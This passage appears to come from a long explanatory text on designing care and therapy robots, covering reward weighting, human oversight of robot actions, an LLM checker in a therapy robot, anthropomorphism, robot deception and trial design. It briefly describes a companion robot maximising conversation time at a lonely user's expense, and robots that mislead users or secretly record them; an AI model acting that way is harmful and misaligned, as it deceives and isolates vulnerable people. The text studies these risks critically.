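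Setting w to zero is also a problem, because a child who walks away learns nothing. Park and colleagues gave engagement and learning equal weight so that Tega wouldn't always choose the most difficult story. They scored engagement from the child's face and whether she answered Tega's questions, and learning from the phrases she used when retelling the story. Each score ran from −100 to 100.

Under this formula, a child who answers with a lively face but repeats none of the story's phrases scores 100 for engagement and −100 for learning, so the reward is 0. A child who sits still and says nothing, then retells the story using a new word in a complex phrase, gets the opposite scores, so the reward is again 0. Most teachers would be happier with the second child's progress.

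Some robots learn from engagement alone, which amounts to setting w to 1. *Learning on the Job* (2022) describes Lindsey, a robot museum guide whose only reward was a camera-based estimate of visitor engagement. Rewarding only engagement is easier to defend for a tour taken for pleasure than for a maths lesson, although a visitor could enjoy the tour and remember none of it.

Measuring learning poorly can have the same effect as giving engagement more weight. In the hint example, waiting adds 0.3 to learning and the instant hint adds 0.2 to engagement, so the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If a short quiz detects only half of the difference in learning, the threshold falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.2), or about 0.43. A team that chose w = 0.5 to be even-handed would then get a robot that gives instant hints. This is a realistic danger because a camera can estimate engagement every second,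 while some learning shows only in a test weeks later.

The team could instead make engagement a minimum requirement. The robot would choose the action that teaches most while keeping engagement above 0.6, and would therefore wait. A minimum of 0.8 would bring back the instant hint, so the team still has to choose a number, but it can base that number on something it can observe, such as the level below which children tend to abandon the game.

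For a companion robot, L might stand for an outcome such as how often its owner sees friends. A robot rewarded for minutes of conversation could score well by chatting to a lonely man on an evening when he might have phoned his sister. Matarić worries that people will tell vulnerable users to rely on their agents, and that this will leave those users more isolated. She thinks the agents should connect people with one another.

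### High automation and high control

Even with a good reward, engineers still have to work out who should make each decision. They have often used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which runs from full human control to full automation. On this scale, every increase in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman objects that the two can vary separately and puts them on different axes.

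Shneiderman's example is a pump that gives hospital patients pain relief. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump sets the dose from sensors and the time of day, but can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient more control, and prevents overdoses by locking for six to ten minutes after each dose. His preferred version keeps the trigger, uses software to work out a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient and reports to a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

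A care robot has many functions, and they belong in different places on this grid.

| Function | Automation | Human control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the time | Low | Low | There is almost nothing to decide |
| Stopping before it hits someone | High | Low | Nobody has time to approve it |
| Playing songs for a sing-along | Low | High | Choosing the songs is part of the fun |
| Medicine reminders | High | High | The robot keeps the schedule, and the resident sets the times and can correct the log |
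| Exercise coaching | High | High | The robot adjusts the difficulty, and the resident picks the exercise and can stop |
| Fall alerts | High | Disputed | The resident may not want anyone to come |

Asking how autonomous the whole robot should be is therefore not very useful. A team could fully automate the emergency stop and still let the residents choose the songs.

Shneiderman is right that a system can have both high automation and high human control. A phone camera focuses by itself, and the user can tap the screen to focus on something else. This works because the user can see where the camera has focused, has time to change it and loses little if one picture is blurred.

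The two conflict if a woman falls in her bathroom and tells the robot not to call the nurse. She may be unhurt and embarrassed, or she may have hit her head and be confused. Calling anyway overrides her, while obeying her disables the alert in the situation it was designed for. Giving her 30 seconds to cancel the alert with a button gives her some control if she can reach it, but delays help by that long if she can't. A longer delay would give her more control but also increase the danger.

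A defender of Shneiderman's claim could say that she should make the decision earlier, while she is well, much as people set a thermostat and let it run. This is probably the best design available. But she may change her mind when she is on the floor, and the robot can't follow both her earlier instruction and her new one.

The pain pump has a similar limit, since a patient who presses the trigger four minutes after a dose gets nothing. Shneiderman accepts such locks as protection against excessive human control, and says that high automation with high control is often, but not always, the goal. His framework is more convincing as advice to look for a design that raises both than as a claim that one exists.

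It also has a single axis for human control, although several people may want to control a care robot. A nurse who can disable the woman's cancel button takes control from her. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. For a care robot, they would need to measure each person's control separately.

### DREAM: a therapist can overrule the robot

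Researchers who test robots with autistic children have often used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls the robot remotely while the child thinks it is acting by itself. DREAM, a European research project on autism therapy, aimed to replace this method with supervised autonomy, in which the robot chooses its own actions but a therapist can stop or change them. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (2017) presents the change as a way to lighten the burden on therapists and give children a more consistent experience.

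A session with the DREAM system, which used the small humanoid NAO, worked like this:

1. Therapists wrote a script for an activity, such as copying gestures or taking turns, that set out the robot's behaviour step by step.
2. Three cameras and two depth sensors at the table recorded the child's gaze, movements, face and voice, and the toys in front of her.
3. Software estimated how likely it was that the child was showing each of a set of behaviours, using recordings that therapists had labelled. It combined these estimates with the history of the session to judge her engagement and performance.
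4. A controller selected the next action in the script. If the child seemed to have lost interest, it paused the script and looked for a way to regain her attention.
5. The therapist saw the proposed action on a screen and could reject it and choose another before the robot moved.
6. The software translated the chosen action into commands for the robot's motors and recorded what happened.

A separate part of the software produced blinks, glances and small movements immediately. This was sensible, since no therapist could approve every blink.

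The project's researchers also proposed that the robot learn from the therapist's choices, so that it would need fewer corrections over time. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) presents this method, called SPARC, as a way for a robot to acquire both social skills and knowledge of a particular task. *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (Senft, 2018) reports a test in an educational game for children. The taught robot behaved much like one under full human control and produced similar educational results. Both robots improved measures of play by 10% to 30% compared with a passive robot.

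The journalist Sarah Wells reported that teachers could train the robot in as little as three hours, but this did not necessarily lighten their workload. Watching a robot closely enough to correct it also takes work. Suppose it proposes an action every ten seconds for half an hour, and 95% of its proposals are good. The therapist has to find nine bad proposals among 180 while also paying attention to the child. As the robot improves, bad proposals become rarer and easier to miss. Shneiderman acknowledges that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have less to do.

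Engineers also have to decide what happens when the therapist does nothing. If the robot goes ahead, it can make a mistake while the therapist is briefly distracted. If it waits for approval, it may freeze in front of the child. A team could let the robot take harmless actions, such as giving praise, without approval and require approval for anything that might upset the child.

### Blossom: a second prompt checks each reply

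Students who did therapy exercises with Blossom at home had no therapist watching. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, describe this system, a forerunner of DART from the same laboratory. They tested it over 15 days with 38 students, some of whom used a text chatbot or ordinary worksheets instead of the robot. A session with the robot went as follows:

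1. The student logged in to a web page, filled in an anxiety questionnaire and chose one of two exercises. One was about finding evidence against a distorted thought, and the other was about identifying what triggers a problem and how to cope with it.
2. The student typed a message.
3. OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 received a short description of the exercise, an instruction to act as a therapist and the conversation so far. It then drafted a reply.
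4. A second prompt gave GPT-3.5 the conversation and the draft, and asked whether the advice was problematic. The model had to answer yes or no.
5. If the draft passed, Blossom spoke it and the text then appeared on the screen. The system filtered out drafts that failed.
6. After the conversation, the student filled in the questionnaire again and the page displayed a university helpline number.

The team wrote more than 200 examples of inappropriate replies and used them to choose the best wording for the checking prompt. It also excluded applicants with moderately severe or severe depression, a reasonable precaution with an untested system. As a result, the study didn't test the checker with the people for whom a bad reply might be most dangerous.

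The checker screened for problematic advice, but many of the students' complaints were about other things. One student said that the robot "always suggested to calm down". It sometimes tried to end conversations early. It also said things like "Let's talk about this next time", which led some students to believe that it would remember them, although the system kept no memory between sessions. A checker could correctly pass all of these replies, because none of them is obviously bad advice.

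Checking one reply at a time also did not keep the conversation on the exercise. Two clinicians read about 10% of the transcripts and found that the model followed the exercise closely at first, but could then move on to explaining psychology or discussing what was holding the student back. They considered this appropriate and similar to what human therapists do. Even so, Kian and colleagues can't be sure how much of the exercise each student completed, and they recommend a checker that keeps track of the steps.

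Using the same model to write and check replies creates another weakness. If GPT-3.5 misinterpreted a student's joke or slang and so gave bad advice, it might misinterpret the same words when checking that advice. A different model, or a person who reads a sample of conversations each day, would be less likely to repeat the error.

GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's most advanced model when the team built the system, but several generations have since replaced it, and DART used GPT-4o. The team left example conversations out of the instructions partly because GPT-3.5 could accept only a limited amount of text. Current models accept far more, so the instructions could include examples and notes from earlier sessions. The students had to type partly because seven open-source speech-recognition packages worked poorly with their range of accents, but DART now offers speech.

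A newer model would probably also make a better checker, but it would still miss problems nobody had asked it to look for. A team building the system today could use separate questions to check whether a reply gives dangerous advice, refers to a memory the system doesn't have or abandons the exercise too soon. The team could also arrange for a person to respond if a student mentions suicide, which a filter on the robot's replies can't do.

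### What Wizard of Oz operation hides

In a Wizard of Oz study, a person interprets what the user does and chooses the robot's response. DREAM gave both jobs to software, with a therapist checking and ready to intervene. The Blossom system used software for the checking too, so it could run at midnight in a student's bedroom, but with no one present who knew the student and could notice that something was wrong.

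Wizard of Oz studies are still useful early in a project. DREAM's researchers began with one involving 11 children and used the results to develop the autonomous version. If children don't benefit from a robot that a skilled person controls, there is little reason to spend years automating it.

A good result is harder to interpret. The operator may understand a mumbled answer, notice the child glance at the door and wait two seconds longer before speaking. Evaluators who watch only the child and the robot can easily credit the robot with this, just as Ida's designers at first overlooked her carers' help. Evaluators also don't see how often software would have misread the child, or how much the operator's time would cost if a school used the robot every day. The results may depend on who was operating the robot and how tired they were.

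Researchers can reduce the problem by showing the operator only what the robot's sensors detect and allowing only actions that the software could choose. They should also record every decision and how long it took, and keep the same record for supervised systems. If a therapist replaces 30 of the robot's 180 proposals in a session, any benefit to the child comes from the robot and those 30 corrections together, so a school that uses the robot without the therapist would be using an untested system.

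## Choosing a body, a voice and how human the machine should seem

Software can give the same hint through a phone, a crocheted robot or a humanoid with a moving face, and people may respond differently to each. A team therefore has to decide what form the machine takes, how it sounds and what it tells people about itself. It also has to consider cost, since a phone app is almost free to copy, while a robot needs motors, charging and repairs.

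### A body or a screen

Researchers have often reported that people engage more with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, cite a 2004 experiment by Kidd and Breazeal in which people were more engaged in a task with a robot than with an animated character, and about as engaged as with a human. They also cite a 2022 review that found robots increased engagement in many kinds of therapy. Because interest in a new device can fade quickly, they examined what happened over two weeks.

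Their transcripts seem to come from the 15-day trial of Blossom described earlier. Of the 28 students they selected, 26 finished, 14 with the robot and 12 with a text chatbot. Both groups did the same exercises by typing. In the robot group, Blossom also spoke the model's messages while turning its head from side to side, and it moved up and down while it waited, as if breathing slowly. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional after that.

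Four trained undergraduates coded every reply the students typed. They judged whether the student was actively engaged, whether the reply revealed much about the student's opinions, judgements or emotions, and how much factual detail it gave about the student. The coders agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.60. The amount of factual detail didn't differ significantly between the groups.

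| Average share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively engaged | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |
| Revealing opinions, judgements or emotions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |

Engagement and disclosure both rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot, and the difference in trend was statistically significant for each (p = 0.03 and 0.01, respectively). Disclosure rose 15 percentage points in the robot group and fell 8 in the chatbot group, a difference of 23 points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 41, calculated from the published test statistics). For engagement, the difference was 16 points, with an interval of about 1 to 31. This is reasonable evidence that the groups diverged, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the true difference is trivial or very large.

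A few people can also change the averages substantially. If one of 12 students goes from fully engaged to not engaged at all, the group's average drops by more than eight points. The median chatbot user's engagement fell only from 89% to 85%, so a few students who lost interest probably account for much of the ten-point fall in the average.

The groups also differed in more than the robot's body, a weakness that a bigger sample would not fix. Students with the robot heard a voice, and researchers came to their homes to help set up the robot. A talking laptop might have provided some of the same benefit. In a fairer comparison, researchers would help the other students set up a laptop at home in the same way and have it speak in Blossom's voice.

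People can also say more about their feelings without feeling better. Kian and colleagues value disclosure because research on human therapy links it to good results, but a student who confides in a machine that stores every word also has more to lose if the data leaks. The study gives a team a good reason to test a body when people have to come back every day and do something difficult, but not when the system is just a medicine log.

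### Why people see minds in machines

People scold their cars and name their vacuum cleaners. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings or intentions to things that aren't human. Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people do it more when a thing resembles a person, when they want to explain or predict its behaviour, and when they lack company. All three conditions often hold when an isolated older person has a companion robot at home.

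People can feel guilty about switching off a whimpering robot even when they know it feels nothing. *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher's philosophical guide to deception by robots, describes an argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel that humanlike signals set off emotional responses at once, before people work out what the machine is.

Surveys support this distinction. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that any AI system already had experiences such as pleasure or pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the answers may have changed. Most of the public, but not most researchers, also thought that an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist. A robot that seems to do a therapist's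 job well might therefore persuade some users that it has feelings, even if its makers never suggest it.

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine may not make them feel less close to it. Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people written answers from a potential partner's dating profile, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. A language model had written all of them. The label made no significant difference to how close people felt, but the quality of the answers and how human they seemed did. Reading a profile is very different from living with a robot, but the result suggests that designers can label a machine honestly with little loss of closeness, and that a label alone won't prevent attachment.

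### Animals, furniture and people

Brooks's warning about humanoids also applies to their individual features. Eyes suggest a robot can see, and a face that turns towards a speaker suggests the robot follows the conversation and will remember it tomorrow. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* discusses this kind of mismatch between what a robot can do and what a person assumes it can do, which some researchers call "dishonest anthropomorphism". Suppose speech recognition fails whenever a resident turns her head away. She would probably blame a tablet for this, but if a humanoid is looking straight at her, she may decide that it is ignoring her or that she has stopped speaking clearly.

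This supports Wendy Ju's argument for looking beyond the human form. If one of her team's robotic footstools rolled up to a tired man's chair, he would understand the offer immediately and wouldn't expect the footstool to hold a conversation. He may still think that it "wants" him to put his feet up, because people read intentions into movement as well as faces, but he loses nothing if he is wrong.

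Robotic furniture suits jobs that need a gesture and some movement. It suits a conversation about a distressing thought less well, because a talking footstool could be more distracting than a plain speaker. Size matters too, whatever the robot's shape. Charlie Kemp, a co-founder of Hello Robot, told the Stanford HAI conference that his company's robots are smaller than an average person so that they fit into ordinary homes.

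An animal form is a compromise, because people expect affection from a pet but don't expect it to talk. PARO has the further advantage that few people have held a seal, so most can't easily compare it with a real one. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* (2026) reports interviews with 13 older adults who had tried a smart home in virtual reality. They associated a robotic cat, and even the voice assistant Alexa, with a pet's companionship, while humanoids seemed more like wardens, which kept watch without inspiring attachment. A simulation with so few people isn't conclusive, but their answers contradict the assumption that a more human shape makes a better companion.

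Some people find toy animals insulting. *Granny and the robots*, a paper on the ethics of robots in elder care, lists infantilisation among its concerns. A retired accountant may not want visitors to find her stroking a plush robot seal. A care home could let her choose the seal, a plainer robot or neither. Shneiderman would start with the plainer robot, because he wants machines to empower people rather than emulate them.

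### A voice and a name

A voice can make a machine seem to have a mind even when its body doesn't. At the same Stanford HAI conference, Matarić stressed how much people differ in the voices, personalities and even background stories they like in a robot, which is a good reason to let users choose. The team still has to pick a default, and many users will never change it.

The default also carries social assumptions. Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford, noted at the conference that 90% of nurses are women. She asked whether a female robot nurse would make patients more compliant and whether a male one would encourage men to enter the profession, and warned that building stereotypes into hardware could amplify them. A team that gives its medicine robot a woman's voice because patients obey it is using a stereotype to get compliance, even if patients take more of their pills.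 It could avoid this by choosing the voice people understand best. Hearing loss in old age usually affects high pitches first, so a clear, fairly low voice may suit a care home better than the most lifelike one.

*Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies to Support Elder Care* reports that older people and carers wanted the humanoid robot Pepper to keep its own funny way of speaking, rather than be personalised to speak like a loved one. One older person said that such imitation would be a deception: "If it's the son, then it's the son". Professional carers worried that residents with advanced dementia might not realise the speaker was a machine.

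They were right to treat this differently from an ordinary pleasant voice. Using a son's voice falsely suggests that he is the one talking, and his mother may respond by asking when he is coming home. The same reasoning applies to names. A name gives people something to call the robot, but it shouldn't be the name of anyone in the family.

### Comfort from a false belief

A woman with dementia who believes that the robot seal PARO is alive may stroke it, tell it about her children, and be calmer afterwards. Researchers can measure this calming effect in trials, but philosophers disagree about whether it is good for her.

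Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, think it generally isn't. They argue that robots can't really care for anyone, so a person who feels cared for by one must be mistaken. Most of us want friends, and would not be satisfied with only believing that we have them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a machine that would give you a convincing but imaginary life better than your own. Most people would refuse to enter it, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that someone whom a robot comforts through an illusion is no better off, and that whoever arranged the illusion has treated that person as an object to manage. They also think that we have a duty, though a lesser one, to see the world as it is.

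On this view, the woman's calm does not count as an improvement in her life, and the home wrongs her by giving her the seal for that purpose. The argument explains why it would be chilling if her daughter stopped visiting because "Mum has the seal now". But the duty to see the world accurately can hardly apply to someone whose illness prevents it. Some of her comfort may also come from the seal's weight and soft fur, which are real. Sparrow and Sparrow allow for people who enjoy a robot without illusions, but they compare this to an interesting view from the window, a poor substitute for human contact.

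Their practical test is whether the people concerned would choose the robot if they fully understood it and had realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer. The woman may no longer be able to hold all that in mind. The home could ask people in the early stages of dementia what they would want later, but someone who said at 70 that she would hate to cuddle a toy might love it at 85.

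Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, judge deception by its effects. Other philosophers had argued that PARO deceives nobody, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that a false belief can arise without anyone intending it. So the woman is deceived even if the staff never told her the seal is alive, and this is wrong if it harms her or society.

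This turns the dispute into something a care home can investigate. Staff can check whether she sleeps better, whether she still joins the others at lunch, and whether her visitors have stopped coming. Losing visitors could matter a great deal. Their earlier paper, *Granny and the robots*, cites a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, although that doesn't prove loneliness caused it. The approach works less well for a woman who is calm and has regular visitors, but whose carers snigger at her for talking to a toy. If lost dignity counts as a harm, she has been wronged, and the home must again ask what she is owed, regardless of how she feels.

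Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such machines to stage magic. A magician creates an illusion, but we don't usually call the show a fraud, because the audience takes part in it. Similarly, *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* found that care professionals went along with residents' reality, talked about robot pets as if they were animals, and thought more about residents' well-being than about deception. In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, however, a doctor who took pride in being honest felt that using such robots meant deceiving people.

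The comparison fits a resident who winks and says she knows the seal is only a toy, but it fits poorly for the woman in the example, who doesn't know she is at a show and can't decide to leave. It is still useful because it draws attention to the performers, who here are the carers. If the home leaves her alone with the seal, she gets only an illusion, but carers who sit with her and talk about it also give her company.

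Danaher denies that PARO's apparent affection is usually deceptive. We can't observe anyone else's feelings directly, so behaviour is our best evidence for them even in humans. He concludes that if a robot behaves consistently and completely as if it has a feeling, we should treat the feeling as genuine for ethical purposes. PARO consistently responds when the woman touches it or makes a sound, so she is right that it responds to her. But it does very little else that a fond animal does, so Danaher would call its affection incomplete rather than false.

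His argument helps least with the woman's belief that PARO is a living seal, because that is a claim about biology and good behaviour can't make it true. She also doesn't know that engineers designed PARO's movements to win people's affection. That design seems a good reason to give the movements less weight as evidence of feeling.

Danaher is more convincing about robots that conceal what they can do. He calls it betrayal when a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. If the seal secretly recorded what the woman said about her children and sent it to the manager, the wrong would have little to do with whether she thought it was alive. Danaher recommends always asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve.

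Public opinion only partly agrees with Danaher. In a study described in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), 498 people judged three deceptive robots. They disapproved most of a cleaning robot that filmed secretly, which matches his dislike of hidden cameras. But they didn't share his relaxed view of pretended feelings, and were less tolerant of a shop robot that pretended to be in pain than of a care robot that lied to a woman with Alzheimer's to spare her distress. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, adds that people should consider the long-term effects on trust in general. For example, a daughter who learns that the staff play along about the seal may start to doubt what they tell her about her mother's falls.

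A care home can decide what to do without settling the philosophy. The staff can avoid telling the woman that PARO is alive, and answer truthfully if she asks. They needn't correct her every time she calls it a good boy, since she may forget the correction but stay upset. Her visits and outings should continue as before. If she starts saving her lunch for the seal or lying awake worrying that it is cold, the belief is hurting her and the staff should put the seal away for a while. Sparrow and Sparrow would still object to giving it to her as a companion, but these steps would prevent most of the harm they fear for her.

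### What the machine says about itself

A machine that talks can make false claims that a seal can't, such as that it missed you. In October 2026, Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* reported a Singapore University of Technology and Design study, published in *Innovation in Aging* as *Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots*, but the headline goes further than the study did.

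In the study, 140 people aged 60 to 89 who lived in the community tried Ami Chat, a talking chatbot that uses a language model and appears as a cartoon Singaporean woman with a warm, colloquial manner. They then answered questions about it and whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, standard factors such as ease of use and health explained 26% of the variation in their intentions. Another 27% was explained by how human the chatbot seemed, how genuine and responsive it felt, and how much the exchange resembled talking to a friend.

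People were more interested in using Ami Chat if they felt confident using it, found it authentic and felt close to it. Among people who felt equally close to it, those who found it more human tended to be less interested, a pattern that appeared only when the researchers accounted for closeness. Closeness and human-likeness may well go together, so people who found Ami Chat more human weren't necessarily less interested overall. Asian Scientist doesn't mention the adjustment for closeness.

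All the participants also used the same chatbot, so the study can't show that older adults prefer one that doesn't pretend to be human over one that does. Yow Wei Quin, who led the research, was more cautious than the headline, saying that people "may" want chatbots that interact well but don't pretend to be people. The team acknowledges that it measured first impressions after a single session, and that intending to use something is not the same as using it. *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot with 32 participants, also linked the quality of the social interaction to people's intentions.

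An experiment by Rüth and Eifler (2026) points slightly the other way. People were a little more willing to use social chatbots that looked more human, although other factors seemed more important. The two results may be compatible because "human-like" can refer to different things. Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, used answers from 373 people to separate a chatbot's human appearance from its apparent capacities, such as thinking or feeling, and from its personality, such as warmth. A user might like a chatbot's friendly face and warm manner but be put off if it claims to have feelings.

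A designer can act on this before the question is settled. They can keep the machine warm and attentive but remove any claims that it lives a human life.

| Moment | Wording to avoid | Wording to try |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | "Hi, I'm Ami, your new friend!" | "Hello, I'm Ami. I'm a computer program you can talk to." |
| The user returns after a week | "I missed you so much." | "Welcome back. Last time you told me your knee was sore. How is it now?" |
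| The user talks about a bereavement | "I know exactly how you feel." | "That sounds very hard. Would you like to tell me about him?" |
| The user asks if it gets lonely | "Only when you're not here." | "No, I'm a program, so I don't get lonely. Do you?" |
| The user wants to stop | "Please don't go yet." | "All right. Your sister said she'd be home this evening, if you'd like to ring her." |

The line about the sore knee only works if the system keeps notes, and the user should know that it does. Some laws require a system to disclose that it is AI, but repeating this in every reply would be tiresome, and cruel while the user is talking about a dead husband. The system could say it at the start, whenever the user asks, and at the next natural pause if the user seems to have forgotten.

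A language model won't keep to this wording unless the team constrains it. The team can forbid claims to a body, a childhood or feelings in the model's instructions, and check each draft for them separately, as the Blossom system does. It should then test the wording by giving half its users the version with "I missed you" and half the version that asks about the knee, keeping the voice and face the same. Over a couple of months it could compare how often people in each group talk to the program and how often they call their families.

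## Designing a test that can show whether people are better off

Testing "I missed you" against a question about a sore knee shows which wording works better, but finding out whether people would be better off with neither takes a different kind of study. Engineers planning such a study and buyers judging one have to think about the same decisions.

A company might sell care homes a talking robot to calm residents with dementia, many of whom become agitated late in the afternoon. The company might report in its brochure that residents smiled during sessions with the robot and that staff rated its usability 90 out of 100.

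### Fix the outcome first

Neither claim in the brochure describes an outcome. A usability score shows that people can operate the robot, and a smiling resident may be responding to the carer who brought it in. A suitable outcome would be residents' agitation between four and seven o'clock after twelve weeks, measured on an established scale, including on days without a session.

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how far these measures can diverge. It studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already had Qrobot, a talking desktop penguin. Half the families, chosen at random, kept using it, and the other half put it out of reach for eight weeks. The children who kept it rated its usability at 98 out of 100, and their guardians reported less anxiety. But their average score for social motivation, also rated by guardians, fell from 35.1 to 30.2, while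 the other group's rose from 32.8 to 41.2. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the company wanted to calm children or prepare them for dealing with people.

Removing the robot also changed other things at home. Eleven of the 18 guardians interviewed in that group mentioned more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and these activities may explain part of the improvement.

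A team that chooses its outcome after seeing the data can nearly always find a result that looks favourable. If it tests ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level, a robot that has no effect still has a 40% chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one. Researchers therefore preregister a study, which means publishing their planned main outcome and analysis before they collect the data.

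The plan should also state the smallest improvement worth having. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no intervention over three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, the therapy chatbot's users improved by 2.7 points more than people who received no intervention. This difference was statistically significant but smaller than the roughly 3.3 points usually considered clinically important. On a second depression questionnaire, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

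Sometimes a session with the robot is meant only to give someone a pleasant half-hour, for example near the end of life. The person's mood during the session is then a legitimate outcome, but the team should say so in advance and compare the robot with another pleasant activity.

### Choose what to compare the robot with

Residents may become calmer because the weather improves or a new nurse arrives, so the team needs a comparison group and should assign people to groups at random. The meaning of any difference between the groups depends on what the comparison group gets.

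| Comparison | What a difference would reflect | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment or a waiting list | The robot, the extra attention and people's hopes, all together | Whether any other new activity would have done as well |
| Usual care | What the whole package adds to the care people already get | Which part of the package helped |
| A person doing the same activity | The effect of using a robot instead of a person | Whether either is better than nothing |
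| The same programme on a screen | The robot's body and movement, if the voice and content match | Whether the programme itself works |
| The same robot switched off | Its movement, sounds and responses | Whether having the object helps |

Treatments tend to look more effective when they are compared with a waiting list. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) analysed 333 trials using Hedges g, the difference between two groups in units of their standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Therapy had an effect of 0.95 against a waiting list but 0.63 against usual care, and the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the trials. People on waiting lists improved less than people in usual care, perhaps because they put off changing anything until their treatment began.

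The choice of comparison can make an even larger difference. In *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, group treatments had an effect size of 0.89 against a waiting list or minimal attention, 0.28 against usual care and −0.12 against other active programmes. Only the first was statistically significant.

In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the therapy chatbot outperformed no intervention by 0.47 standard deviations on the first depression questionnaire, and ChatGPT did so by 0.44. The 0.03 difference between the chatbots doesn't prove they are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval ran from the therapy chatbot being 0.46 better to 0.39 worse. But a buyer who saw only the therapy chatbot's result against no intervention might have paid for a specialised product when a general chatbot does about as well.

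Comparing a robot with the same robot switched off isolates the effect of its behaviour, but the switched-off robot isn't a neutral control. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* warns that a credible control can contain active ingredients of its own. A soft toy may well comfort someone, which is one reason to include usual care as well. An Australian trial listed in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* did this, comparing PARO with both a plush toy and usual care.

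Researchers can also compare a robot with both a person and a screen in the same experiment. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) describes an experiment in which 24 autistic children each spent six minutes with a robot, an adult and a computer game, in random order. This design suits immediate effects, such as how much a child talks, but not lasting ones, because those would carry over from one condition to the next.

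The groups should differ only in what the team wants to test. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) gave children with autism or Down syndrome five therapy sessions with a real dog, five with a robot dog, or none. The group with the real dog improved most on two of six social and emotional skills, but other differences between the groups could have affected the result. The researchers recruited the robot group separately and later, and those children travelled to the university to see one of the researchers, while the others saw therapists near their homes.

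For a buyer, the most useful comparison is often with whatever else the money would buy. If the robot costs as much as an extra hour of a carer's time each afternoon, the home should want it tested against that hour.

### Decide who rates the outcome

In their review of randomised trials, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that residents and carers inevitably notice a robot. But the person who scores the outcome need not know which residents had one. A nurse from another home could rate videos of residents at supper, with no robot in view. Afterwards the team can ask her to guess each resident's group. If she does much better than chance, something has revealed the groups to her.

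Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of how trial results change when people know who is in which group. One of these studies compared informed and uninformed raters within the same trials, and informed raters made treatments look better by about 0.2 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.4). A robot that has no effect could therefore appear to have a small benefit if raters know who used it. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias and makes the false benefit look more certain.

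The guardians in the Qrobot trial knew whether the robot was in use, but their expectations probably don't explain the whole result. Meng and colleagues also tested the children directly, by asking them to identify feelings from pictures of eyes. Scores rose by about three points out of 28 without the robot and fell slightly with it.

### Run the study until the novelty has worn off

People pay attention to anything new. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* reports that a wine-recommending robot in a small supermarket attracted people who had no intention of buying wine. Shoppers' behaviour also differed greatly from what their survey answers suggested.

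*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines long-term interaction as lasting beyond the period in which novelty fades. No fixed number of weeks guarantees that novelty has faded, so the team should track use and continue the test until use has been level for about a month.

Early ratings can also be too low. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports on 70 robots placed in homes for up to six months, with data collected six times. Users' ratings fell at first and later rose, so a study that stopped at the low point would have underestimated how highly users would come to rate the robot. Familiarity can also both help and hinder the same user. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant felt better prepared in later sessions but reflected less, because the robot had become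 predictable.

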